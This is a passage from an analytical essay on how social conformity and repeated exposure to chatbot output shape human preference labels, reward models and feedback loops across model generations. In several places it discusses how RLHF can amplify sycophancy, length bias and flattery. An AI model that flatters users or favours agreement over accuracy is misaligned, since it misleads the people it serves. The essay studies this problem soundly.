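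Similar changes have occurred in writing, and not only in English. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had a GPT model complete sentences from news articles and compared its wording with the original endings. For each language, Juzek picked the 20 content words that the model overused most. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in the news in 26 of the 34 languages. Across all 34, their use rose by an average of 15.1%, while the use of comparison words that the model did not overuse fell by 4.5%.

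Some of the later articles may contain chatbot-written text, in which case the journalists' own habits need not have changed. The same doubt applies to the evidence reviewed in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), including a decline in the variety of writing styles on Reddit and in scientific papers. The podcasts are better evidence of changed habits, though they cover only people who speak in public.

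### From using a word to preferring an answer

People can use a word more often without liking it more. In conversation, they tend to say whatever comes to mind first, and a word comes to mind more easily after they have heard it a lot. Someone could say "delve" without noticing and still be irritated by an essay full of it. A person who writes short, plain emails may also enjoy reading long answers with headings. The podcast data record how people speak, so they are not direct evidence of the choices people make as readers when they give preference labels.

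Yakura and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's word choices affect which words people use and prefer in an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they then had to pick the word they preferred, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

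Excluding descriptions with neither word, the chatbot's word made up about 72% of uses (58 of 81), compared with 63% of explicit choices. Exposure affected both what people said and what they preferred, though it seems to have affected what they said somewhat more.

That 63% is the closest result to a preference label in the research on exposure. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a gap of about 0.5 between two options' scores, which matters mainly when the options are otherwise nearly equal. Synonyms are nearly equal almost by definition, whereas two AI answers often differ in accuracy and content as well as wording. The participants made their choices within minutes of the game, so we don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

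Exposure may also make a style less appealing. Han describes how a word that models favour can spread at first because people keep encountering it, and later get a reputation for sounding polished, generic or inauthentic. If something similar happens with whole answers, one experienced user may come to like the typical chatbot style while another learns to recognise it and rates it lower. The average preference could then stay the same even though both users' tastes have changed.

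*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to testing long exposure, with a three-week experiment on 1,364 people. Participants either discussed personal topics, such as relationships and everyday habits, with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI to talk to. They rated how inclined they were to seek advice from AI and from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This small difference appeared early and persisted for all three weeks. It does not show whether the AI changed which of two answers people would choose.

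No published study seems to have varied how much chatbot output people read over weeks or months and then measured which AI answers they preferred. Comparing heavy users with light users is a poor substitute. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly found the chats 0.43 standard deviations more useful than other participants did. Regular use may have made them like chatbots more, but people who like chatbots are also more likely to use them regularly.

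Following the same people over time avoids part of this problem. In *PRISM-X*, ratings from 2023 still helped to predict participants' choices two years later, when about six times as many of them used chatbots daily, so their tastes can't have changed completely. But the study had no comparison group that stayed away from chatbots, so it is hard to tell a modest drift caused by AI from changes that would have happened anyway.

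## What does a reward model learn from socially formed labels?

A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not how much of the choice came from the rater's own preference and how much from a guess about other people. Economists have a simple way to write a choice as the sum of these two parts. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, started from logistic models of choice, which use the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry model, and added a term for the desire to conform. For a rater who compares answers A and B, this gives:

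P(A) = σ(h + J·m), where m = 2p − 1

Here h is the rater's private preference, measured as the gap between the scores that A and B would get from private labels. The rater believes that a share p of their peers would choose A. The formula turns this belief into m, which is 0 if the rater expects an even split, 1 if they expect everybody to choose A, and −1 if they expect everybody to choose B. J is the weight the rater gives to their peers, so only the private preference counts if J is 0.

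A reward model has no access to h, J or m. Training fits its scores to the share of raters who chose A, so the score gap it learns is h + J·m, and the labels don't show how much of that gap is h.

No published study seems to have measured J for people who rate AI answers, so the values below are only illustrations. The experiment in Bern gives a rough sense of scale. There, 72% of students supported stronger trade unions when the rest of the group had supported them, and 29% did when the group had opposed them. If a unanimous group corresponds to an m of 1 or −1, J was about 0.9. But those students sat face to face with the group, while most raters work alone.

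### Two worked cases

Suppose h = 0.4, so 60% of raters would privately choose A, and J = 1. At first, raters correctly guess that 60% of their peers privately prefer A. This makes m = 0.2 and raises the share who choose A to 65%. If raters notice the change, perhaps through feedback on how often they agree with others, they come to expect 65%, and the share rises to 67%. It settles at about 68%, where raters' expectations match their choices. The learned gap is then 0.76, nearly twice the private gap of 0.4.

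The reward model still ranks A above B, but the inflated advantage can change its preference when it has to weigh one quality against another. Suppose private labels would give a longer answer an advantage of 0.4 and a more accurate answer an advantage of 0.6. Raters expect their peers to reward length, as in the example above, but don't know what their peers think about accuracy, so the reward model learns 0.76 for length and 0.6 for accuracy. If these advantages add, it prefers a long, inaccurate answer to a short, accurate one by 0.16. With private labels, it would have preferred the short, accurate answer by 0.2.

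Stronger influence can reverse the order of A and B themselves. Suppose that h = −0.2, so only 45% of raters would privately choose A, and that J = 3. If each rater believes that 90% of the others choose A, then m = 0.8 and peers add Jm = 2.4 to the sum. The total is 2.2, so 90% of raters choose A. The raters' beliefs about each other are correct, so they have no reason to revise them. The reward model learns that A is better by 2.2, although most raters privately prefer B.

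If the same raters had expected only 5% to choose A, about 5% would have done so, and the learned gap would have been −2.9. Which outcome they reach depends on their starting beliefs. With these values, an expected share above 60% grows to 90%, and one below 60% shrinks to 5%.

### When several outcomes are possible

The cause is easiest to see when raters have no private preference (h = 0). Near an even split, each extra percentage point in the share expected to choose A raises the actual share by J/2 points. With J = 1, raters who expect 60% to choose A produce a share of 55%. If they then expect 55%, they produce about 52%, and the share keeps falling toward 50%. With J = 3, an expected share of 60% produces 65%, which then produces 71%. The growth stops at about 93%, because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat there.

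Only when J exceeds 2 can raters with no private preference settle on a large majority for A or an equally large majority for B. An even split is also self-consistent, but even the slightest departure from it grows. Brock and Durlauf prove more generally that several outcomes become possible once social influence exceeds a threshold.

With J = 3, there are two stable outcomes only if between about 40% and 60% of raters would privately choose A. So even strong herding makes the result arbitrary only for pairs on which raters are privately fairly evenly split, but these are also the pairs where Wu's reversed labels did the most damage.

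These cases assume that raters eventually learn what others choose. Raters who work alone with little feedback may stay wrong about this for a long time. If h = 0.4 and J = 1, but raters believe that only 30% of their peers choose A, the two parts of the sum cancel out. The labels then split evenly and don't show the raters' private preference for A.

### Why more labels do not help

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of independent errors, but not of an error that all the labels share. Suppose that 60% of raters privately prefer A, but social influence raises the share who choose it to 68%. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about nine points, so the developer can't rule out that the private share is 60%. With 10,000 labels, the margin is about one point. The developer can be confident that between 67% and 69% of raters choose A, but would be wrong to conclude that the same share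 privately prefer it.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a moderate error into a large one. In theory, it multiplies the language model's starting odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/k), where k is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the odds start even and k is 0.2, the trained model writes A 88% of the time with a gap of 0.4 and 98% of the time with a gap of 0.76. In the case with J = 3, a model trained on private labels would have written A only 27% of the time, but one trained on the actual labels writes it almost always.

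Training can amplify a shared tendency in this way, as it does with answer length. According to the review of earlier research in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), preference data is slightly skewed towards longer answers, and RLHF makes the skew much larger. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to shifts in raters' state when they judge, and proposes auditing the labels for the correlations such shifts would leave.

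Balancing the opinions in a dataset's prompts does not always stop a reward model from learning its raters' bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters who tend to reward answers that agree with the opinion in the prompt. If half the prompts favour a policy and half oppose it, these raters' labels may not favour either side overall. But the reward model can still learn that agreement is good, because the raters tend to reward it whichever side the prompt takes. The paper conjectures that this bias is weaker when the person who judges the answers did not write the prompt.

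How strongly raters reward agreement also depends on who they are and on their task. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared three datasets and found that labels from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF often favoured the more validating answer, while labels from Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries, often disfavoured it. Raters may have favoured some validating answers because the user's claim was correct. None of this research shows that raters picked up these tendencies from one another.

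### The reflection problem

We usually can't estimate J from the labels and subtract the social part. Manski (1991) explains why in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a working paper that became a well-known article in 1993. People in the same group often behave alike, which may be because they follow each other, have similar backgrounds or work under similar conditions. Manski calls the difficulty of separating these explanations the *reflection problem*.

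*Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) explains the analogy behind the name. Someone who doesn't understand mirrors sees a person and their reflection move at almost the same time. The person could be moving the image, the image could be moving the person, or both could be responding to something else. Watching more people in front of more mirrors wouldn't show which explanation is right. The observer would need to know something about optics or human behaviour.

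In Manski's simplest model, a person's expected behaviour is the sum of a personal part and b times the group's average behaviour. If the personal part averages 0.4 and b is 0.5, the group's average is 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The average is also 0.8 if the personal part averages 0.8 and people ignore each other (b = 0), so the average alone can't show which explanation is right. Data from several groups can separate the two only if the characteristics that define the groups are moderately related to those that affect behaviour directly. The data can't separate them if these characteristics are unrelated or if one determines the other.

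The label equation has the same difficulty. Suppose 90% of labels favour A and raters know this. The table shows four explanations that fit the data equally well.

| Weight given to peers (J) | Private preference (h) | Share who would privately choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 3 | −0.2 | 45% |

The table also assumes that raters think about other raters, but they might be thinking about the developer, the typical user or their own friends. Manski shows that a researcher who doesn't know which group people refer to can't work it out from their behaviour, and can't establish whether there is any social influence. For example, an analyst may suspect that raters copy others from their own country. Raters' choices will, on average, equal their country's average even if nobody copies anyone, because that average is calculated from those choices.

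Even when the group is known, its members' characteristics can matter as well as their choices. Durlauf, in *A Framework for the Study of Individual Behavior and Social Interactions*, gives the example of friendliness in a university department. A professor may be friendlier because colleagues are friendly, or less friendly because colleagues earn more. Similarly, a rater may follow colleagues' choices, or may be more careful because the colleagues are lawyers. Hiding the colleagues' votes would stop the rater from copying them, but the rater might still be more careful because of who the colleagues are.

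*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reward models without discussing peers. In its model, a label depends on the real difference in value between two answers, how closely the rater attends to that difference, and a "default", such as a liking for familiar formats. The default is an added term, like J·m in the label equation. Xing proves that any set of true values can explain the observed choices perfectly, given suitable defaults. A bigger reward model or more ordinary labels can't remove this ambiguity.

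Checking how well the Bradley–Terry model fits the data doesn't solve the problem either, because herding can occur without producing cycles or any other sign of a bad fit. Xing did, however, find cycles in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. They accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the results, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant, although it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

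### What would separate private preference from influence

An experiment could measure J by varying what raters believe about their peers. Suppose a developer randomly divides raters into two groups, tells one that 70% of earlier raters chose A, and tells the other that 30% did. If the raters believe this, m is 0.4 in the first group and −0.4 in the second. If 69% of the first group and 50% of the second then choose A, the gaps are 0.8 and 0. Changing m by 0.8 therefore changes the gap by 0.8, so J = 1 and h = 0.4.

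The developer wouldn't have to lie, because small samples of earlier raters often differ and it could show each group a real one. The random assignment is essential. If the developer only asked raters what they thought others would choose, those who liked A would probably guess that more people would choose it, and it would be unclear whether the guess had influenced the choice or the other way round. Still, asking raters about their beliefs would be useful alongside an experiment. Manski argues that economists have relied too much on assumptions about what people expect when they could have asked.

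Such an experiment would measure the effect of *displayed* votes. A number on the screen is more noticeable than a vague idea of what the employer wants, so J could be quite different for raters who see no votes. The estimate would also average over raters and pairs, and some people surely care more than others about what their peers think.

Raters' response times could also help a developer to distinguish two equally good answers from two whose difference is hard to notice. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but their response times were informative, because people took longer over close calls. Response times would be less useful for detecting herding, because a quick response could come from a rater who found the choice easy or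 from one who just chose what they expected the majority to choose.

### Raters who imagine different audiences

So far we have assumed that all raters have the same peers in mind, but one may think of a beginner and another of an expert, especially if the instructions are vague. Coyne points out that OpenAI asked its InstructGPT raters to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but that this leaves open whether they should judge harmlessness by company policy, their community's standards or their own. Coyne calls the resulting mixture of standards *fragmentation* and suggests that it may partly explain why raters often disagree. Lambert likewise considers it an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

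An imagined audience is an example of *hidden context*, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects a label but is not in the reward model's input. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count here is the average share of raters who choose it over each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair equally likely to appear.

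Suppose raters compare three explanations of how vaccines work. A is in plain language, B is technical and well organised, and C is technical and badly organised. Sixty percent of raters imagine a beginner and rank them A, B, C. The other 40% imagine a medical student and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share who choose it over the other two answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A (plain) | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
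| B (technical, well organised) | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C (technical, badly organised) | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although most raters chose A over both B and C. If C had not been in the dataset, A would have scored highest. A developer who took the scores as a measure of what people like best would give everyone the technical explanation, including the beginners most raters had in mind.

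Because of this averaging, herding on one pair can also change the ranking of another. Suppose three other answers, again called A, B and C, have private scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Then 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 69% prefer A to C. Now suppose everyone hears that B is much better than C, and the share choosing B over C rises to 92%. B now wins an average of 66% of its comparisons, compared with 64.5% for A, so the reward model ranks B first, even though the labels that compare A and B directly haven't changed and still favour A.

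Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. If they make up 80% of users, the reward model learns to leave the information out, even if including it would bother them only slightly and help the other 20% enormously. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even an unlimited number of them.

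Their proposed remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained one version of the model on both kinds of label without marking which were which, the answers themselves accounted for 53% of the variation in scores. When they trained it on only one kind, the figure was 89% for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. The lower figure for the combined labels shows that the method had detected a mix of different standards.

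This method could probably detect that raters imagine different audiences, because they would disagree more than the text of the answers can explain. It would be much less likely to detect that they all herd in the same direction, because herding would reduce disagreement and make the labels look unusually free of hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that Borda counts give people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the vaccine example, a rater who wants A to win could claim to prefer C to B, to lower B's average. Such a rater is influenced by what others are likely to choose, but doesn't conform to it. One person among thousands has little to gain from this, but an organised group might gain more.

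### Is the social part an error?

Subtracting J·m from the labels makes sense only if the developer wants private preferences. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, who can *extend* the designers' judgement to new cases, provide *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks, or exercise *authority* over how the system should behave. The table shows how these roles apply to social influence.

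| Role | What the label should express | What other people's opinions contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would choose | Peers are useful only as a clue to the designers' wishes |
| Evidence about facts | What the rater has reason to believe | Others' reasons can help; copied verdicts add nothing |
| Evidence about a community | The rater's own view, or an estimate of the community's | A guess is welcome if the developer asked for one |
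| Authority | The rater's decision as a representative of the public | Discussion may be fine; deferring to the designers is not |

The case for keeping the social part of raters' preferences is strongest for norms. Whether a joke is offensive or a greeting is too familiar depends on what people in a community think, and a rater who knew nothing about their views couldn't judge it. In Coyne's view, the community's beliefs or values constitute such standards. If developers removed everything raters had learned from others, they would have little left to measure.

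A similar argument applies to taste, since hardly anyone comes to like short paragraphs or dry humour in isolation. The private preference h is therefore itself partly social. Wanting to fit in isn't necessarily a mistake, because in the framework Durlauf describes, other people's behaviour can be part of what makes an option valuable to a person. Someone can genuinely enjoy a song more because their friends love it.

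But the user may not share the rater's reason for conforming. People who listen to the same music as their friends get the pleasure of fitting in. A rater who picks the answer colleagues would pick may get approval or a bonus for agreement, but a user who later reads that answer alone gets neither. So the social part of a rater's preference can be real and still be a bad guide to what users want. It's a better guide when the user also has an audience to please, such as when they ask for help with a wedding speech.

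Even for norms, it matters how the developer counts the labels. Suppose that 60% of a community consider a joke harmless and 40% find it offensive. If raters give their own opinions, the labels split 60–40. If each rater correctly guesses the majority view, every label is "harmless" and the 40%'s view goes unrecorded. Coyne argues that developers who want to know a community's views should keep the percentages, because they are trying to measure the spread of opinion.

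Counting one opinion many times is just as objectionable when raters provide evidence about facts. Each rater may have had a sensible reason to copy, as in an information cascade, but the copies add no evidence.

A defender of socially formed labels could reply that elections work similarly. Voters persuade each other, and nobody discounts the votes of people who changed their minds after talking to a friend. If raters are to exercise authority as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", perhaps they should be allowed to debate. A persuaded rater now holds the new opinion, so it is part of h, and the rater would choose the same way even if no one else found out.

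This reply works when raters are persuaded, but not when a rater matches the others only because they expect pay or approval for it. In the J = 3 case, 90% of raters choose A, but half of them would switch to B if they stopped caring about their peers. One could call the majority for A a norm, since raters follow it. But it would be a norm of the rating task, sustained by raters' expectations of each other, and users would have no reason to follow it.

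For a developer who wants to predict which answer users will like, the social part of the labels is mostly error, except where users' own judgement depends on other people's views. Even then, the labels should reflect how many people hold each view, not how many raters guessed it was more popular.

A developer's claims about its labels also have to match how it collected them. Coyne considers agreement between raters a reasonable check when there is a single standard to meet, set by either the designers or the facts, but not when raters are meant to represent a population. A company that dismisses raters for unusual choices and then says its model reflects the public's preferences is implying that raters judged independently when it didn't let them. Coyne warns that this claim can also make the company look less responsible for its model's behaviour than it is.

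Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of judgement. Experts could check the dose of a medicine, a representative sample could say what is offensive or decide how a chatbot should handle political controversies, and the developer could largely settle questions of tone. Raters would then know whether to give their own view or guess somebody else's. The developer would still have to decide how much each judgement counts when they conflict, and Coyne acknowledges that this raises the same question of whose judgement should prevail.

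## What happens when each model learns from preferences the last one shaped?

In the last section's examples, private preferences stayed the same however many labels the developer collected, but they might change over several generations of models. If people come to like what they often read, one model's output alters the tastes of the people whose choices train the next, creating a *feedback loop*. A slight influence could add up over successive rounds, or fade because people have plenty of other things to read.

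### Users and models that change together

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a simple version of the loop. It has no separate reward model. Users pick the outputs they like, and the picks become training data. Each round has four steps:

1. The model produces K candidates.
2. A user picks one. Candidates with higher scores are more likely to win, according to an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to K options.
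3. The developer trains the next model on the picks, sometimes mixed with *reference data* from outside the loop.
4. Users' preferences move part of the way towards the new model's average output.

Two equations describe the round, with a prime marking the new values:

p′(x) = (1 − η)·p_ref(x) + η·p(x)·H(x)

w′ = (1 − β)·w + β·φ̄(p′)

In the first equation, p(x) is the share of the model's output that is type x, p_ref(x) is that type's share of the reference data, and η is the fraction of the training data that comes from users' picks. H(x) measures how much picking favours x. If it is 1.1, type x is 10% more common among the picks than among the candidates. In the second equation, w lists how much users value each feature of an output, φ̄(p′) is the average of those features in the new model's output, and β is the adaptation rate. An output's score is the sum of its features weighted by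 w. The parameter τ multiplies the differences between scores, so users choose more decisively when τ is large.

Suppose a chatbot writes half its answers in a plain style and half in an ornate one. Users score plain answers 0.1 higher, see two candidates at a time (K = 2) and have τ = 1 and β = 0.5. The developer trains the next model only on the answers they pick (η = 1). Half the time both candidates have the same style, so the pick doesn't affect the mix. Otherwise, users choose the plain one with probability σ(0.1), or 52.5%. The next model therefore writes plainly 25% + 50% × 52.5% = 51.2% of the time.

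The users then adapt. Plain answers now lead ornate ones by 0.025 (2.5 percentage points), and the preference gap moves halfway from 0.1 towards that figure, to 0.062. The table continues the calculation and compares the results with those for users whose preferences never change.

| Round | Plain answers, preferences adapt | Preference gap | Plain answers, gap fixed at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.10 | 50% |
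| 1 | 51.2% | 0.06 | 51.2% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 3 | 52.7% | 0.05 | 53.7% |
| 10 | 61% | 0.18 | 62% |
| 20 | 94% | 0.81 | 73% |

Adaptation slows the shift toward plain answers at first, because the output is more balanced than the users' taste and reading it weakens their preference for plain answers. Once plain answers have a clear lead, reading the output strengthens that preference instead, and the shift speeds up.

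### What decides the winner

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) had already analysed the case in the last column. They prove that when preferences are fixed and the developer trains only on users' picks, the model ends up producing only the outputs that users score highest. Their real-life example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users choose one to enlarge, and a public dataset, JourneyDB, collects the enlarged pictures.

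Ferbach and colleagues also show that when users pick from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as one run of RLHF with a penalty of 1/t for moving away from the starting model. Each further round is therefore equivalent to lowering that penalty.

If preferences are fixed, whatever users liked best at the start wins, provided the first model sometimes produces it, but if preferences adapt, something they liked less can win. Suppose the chatbot in the example starts with 60% plain answers, while users prefer ornate ones by 0.1. After one round, the share of plain answers has dropped to 59%, but users have read so many of them that they now prefer plain answers by 0.04. From then on plain answers are both more common and preferred, so they take over completely, whereas the ornate style would have won if β had been zero.

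Wei and colleagues prove that any style can be the permanent winner if no other style has exactly the same features. Once a style is common enough and users' preferences are close enough to its features, its share approaches 100%, and the share of everything else shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. But "close enough" is a strong condition. In the two-style example, the theorem applies only once one style makes up more than about 95% of the output, in round 21. It therefore covers the last stage of lock-in but not how a small lead grows into a large one. In their introduction, Wei and colleagues make a broader claim, that any item with even a slight advantage in users' current preferences eventually dominates. The 60–40 example contradicts this, because users preferred ornate answers at the start and plain ones won.

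### How much outside data is enough?

Wei and colleagues prove that lock-in cannot occur if enough of the training data comes from a fixed outside source rather than from people's picks. The loop then has only one stable outcome and reaches it from any starting point, so an early lead makes no lasting difference.

The guarantee requires η to be smaller than 1/(L_p + 2L_w), where L_p and L_w measure how sensitive the retraining step is to the model's current output and to users' preferences, respectively. At τ = 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so picks must make up fewer than 1 in 357 training examples, and the rest, more than 99.7%, must come from outside. If preferences were fixed, the limit would still be 1 in 139.

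These are worst-case figures for any number of styles with any features, and far less reference data can be enough. In the two-style example, reference data with equal shares of both styles brings the output back to an even split if it makes up more than 20% of the training data. At 10%, the style that gets ahead levels off at about 87% of the output.

Ferbach and colleagues give a weaker guarantee under a milder condition. If preferences are fixed and the outputs users pick make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates users choose from, the model's output stays within a set distance of the reference data. The share must be below half when users choose between two candidates, and below a quarter when they choose among four.

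Wei and colleagues also ran the loop with real generative models and simulated users, whose picks followed the formula. One model generated small pictures in ten classes. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes went from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats took over. When real pictures made up 90% of the training data, the classes stayed nearly even in both cases. With half real pictures, airplanes levelled off at around 50%. Similarly, when the small language model GPT-2 generated news stories and trained on picks alone, sports rose above 90% of the output within ten rounds.

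The stability seen with outside data is an experimental finding that the theorem can't explain. At τ = 5, the value used in the experiments, the guarantee holds only if picks make up at most about one in ten billion training examples, but they made up 10% of the examples.

We can also learn less about changing preferences from the experiments than the paper's title suggests. The adaptation rate was 0.01, so after 20 rounds at least 82% of the users' preference was still their original one. The takeover by airplanes is mostly what Ferbach and colleagues would have predicted for fixed tastes. Raising the rate to 0.3 slowed the takeover, as in the first rounds of the two-style example.

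Real users may also be less decisive than this. At τ = 5, someone who cares only about airplanes picks an airplane over a cat 99% of the time. At τ = 1, they do so 73% of the time, and when the experiment was run with that setting, the classes were still close to balanced after 20 rounds. The raters in OpenAI's projects agreed on roughly three-quarters of comparisons, so they were probably closer to τ = 1.

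Developers can also choose outside data to protect particular kinds of output. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four image classes to keep at least 8% of the output. A mix with one-third reference data, nearly all of it from those four classes, met this target after 20 rounds, while a mix with half reference data, spread evenly over all ten classes, did not. The same method fell slightly short with GPT-2, where world news ended at 14%, below its 15% target. GPT-2 did not reproduce the proportions in its training data, and its output was uneven even when that data was perfectly balanced.

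Outside data is harder to define for preference labels. People who use chatbots every day can provide new labels, but earlier models may have influenced their preferences. Labels from 2022 are largely free of that influence, but they compare answers from models that nobody uses any more.

### Does part of people's taste stay put?

In Wei and colleagues' equations, people's starting preferences eventually disappear. With β = 0.5, they have less than 0.1% of the weight after ten rounds. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes instead that part of what a model predicts, such as the quality of a video on a recommendation site, never depends on the model.

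Applied to preference labels, the simplest version is:

new gap = s + b × previous gap

Here s is the lasting part of people's preference for answer A over B, and b is the strength of the previous model's influence. If s is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the gap that successive models learn goes from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.7 and settles at 0.8, which is twice people's lasting preference and still favors A.

If b is 1 or more, the gap grows without limit. Hardt proves that a developer can prevent this by penalising large scores strongly enough, or by rescaling the scores after each round. The scores then approach the proportions of the lasting preferences, however weak those are. If clicks depend 90% on how prominently a site displays an item and only 10% on its quality, repeated retraining still eventually ranks items by quality. This may be slow. The proof guarantees only that the error, measured as an angle,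 shrinks by about a tenth per round, so 12% of it could remain after 20 rounds.

The reassuring result assumes that the model influences every kind of preference equally. If reading chatbots affects only people's taste for length, with b = 0.5, the loop doubles the advantage of longer answers but doesn't change the advantage of accurate ones. Length can then outweigh accuracy, as it did through herding in the last section's example. Hardt notes that when the influence varies across preferences, the stable outcome need not be proportional to the lasting signal. A lasting preference also isn't necessarily a good one, since retraining will settle on flattery if people have always liked it.

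How much of people's taste lasts therefore matters more than how strongly a model influences them in any one round. In *PRISM-X*, old ratings still had predictive value after two years, which is weak evidence that some taste lasts. But two years is a short time, and the participants may already have shared tastes that chatbots had influenced by 2023.

### Shared and personal writing assistants

In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) also assume that people keep a style of their own. In their model, each person's writing ends up as a mixture of the style they prefer and their AI assistant's style. The assistant may be shared or personal, and the developer may or may not retrain it on what people write.

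Suppose one author prefers contractions in 10% of sentences and another in 50%. Their assistant starts at 20%, and both authors give it half the weight. The model's equations give these results.

| Assistant | First author | Second author | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Shared, never retrained | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| Shared, retrained on both authors | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
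| Personal, half the feedback from its own author | 17% | 43% | 27 points |
| Personal, all the feedback from its own author | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

Sharing an assistant halves the difference between the authors. Retraining it on their writing moves the common style towards their average but doesn't reduce the difference any further. So people could become more alike without a feedback loop, for example by using a single popular chatbot that never learned from them.

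Thejaswi and colleagues prove this for authors who all give the assistant the same weight. In their main simulations, where the weights varied among 100 authors, retraining a shared assistant did reduce diversity somewhat. Personal feedback preserved more diversity, which by their measure was 0.057 when personal assistants learned only from the whole population and 0.171 when each learned only from its own author.

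Greater similarity can be useful, because a common style is easier to read. But Thejaswi and colleagues show that authors who choose for themselves how much to conform may conform too much. An author who conforms gains clarity but also makes everyone else a little less distinctive, a loss the author doesn't bear. As in Banerjee's restaurant queue, a sensible choice leaves others worse off. If other authors' distinctiveness has no value to anyone, this problem disappears and conformity is simply helpful standardisation.

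In the last row of the table, each personal assistant ends up repeating its author's own style. The authors stay different, but neither learns from the other. A measure of diversity between people doesn't capture this drawback of personal assistants.

### Counting the same opinion twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) is about beliefs as well as tastes. Qiu, He and colleagues propose that people and AI could become increasingly sure of something false because each treats the other as independent evidence. A person tells a chatbot what they think, the developer trains it on many such opinions, and the person later takes the chatbot's answer as confirmation.

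In the mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes a new, imperfect measurement every round. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and announces the result. People then combine their own measurements with the announcement, giving the announcement a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other side's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 means dividing it by ten. Nobody corrects for the AI's belief partly repeating their own.

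Each time confidence passes from the AI to the people and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 people and weights λ₁ and λ₂ of 0.11 each, this product is 1.21. At that rate, the recycled confidence grows exponentially and eventually outweighs the real evidence from new measurements, which add the same amount each round. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's belief always settles on the truth if the product is 1 or less, and never does if it is greater than 1.

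Qiu and colleagues point out that a billion users don't necessarily put a chatbot far above the threshold, because trust in each opinion tends to fall as the group grows. If the AI averages people's beliefs instead of adding up their confidence, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂. False beliefs then lock in only if people trust the AI more than its stated confidence justifies.

A reward model partly resembles both cases. Copied labels make its training data look more conclusive, as repeated opinions do when the AI adds up confidence. But adding labels with the same split doesn't widen the gap between two answers' scores, and users see only an answer, not the number of labels behind it. The proof also concerns a question with a correct answer, so it applies more directly to factual errors than to taste.

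Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The model also played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. Each simulated person then revised their opinion based on how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. After 200 rounds, the varied opinions on each of the four topics had almost converged, close to one end of the scale.

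The simulation had no human participants, and the simulated people received no new evidence about the topics. Since one language model simulated everyone, some of the agreement may reflect that model's biases. The simulation shows that the loop can produce lock-in under these conditions, but not how likely lock-in is among people who also read the news and argue with their friends.

### Did ChatGPT's users become less diverse?

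Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a free website over a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages are in the tree. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion.

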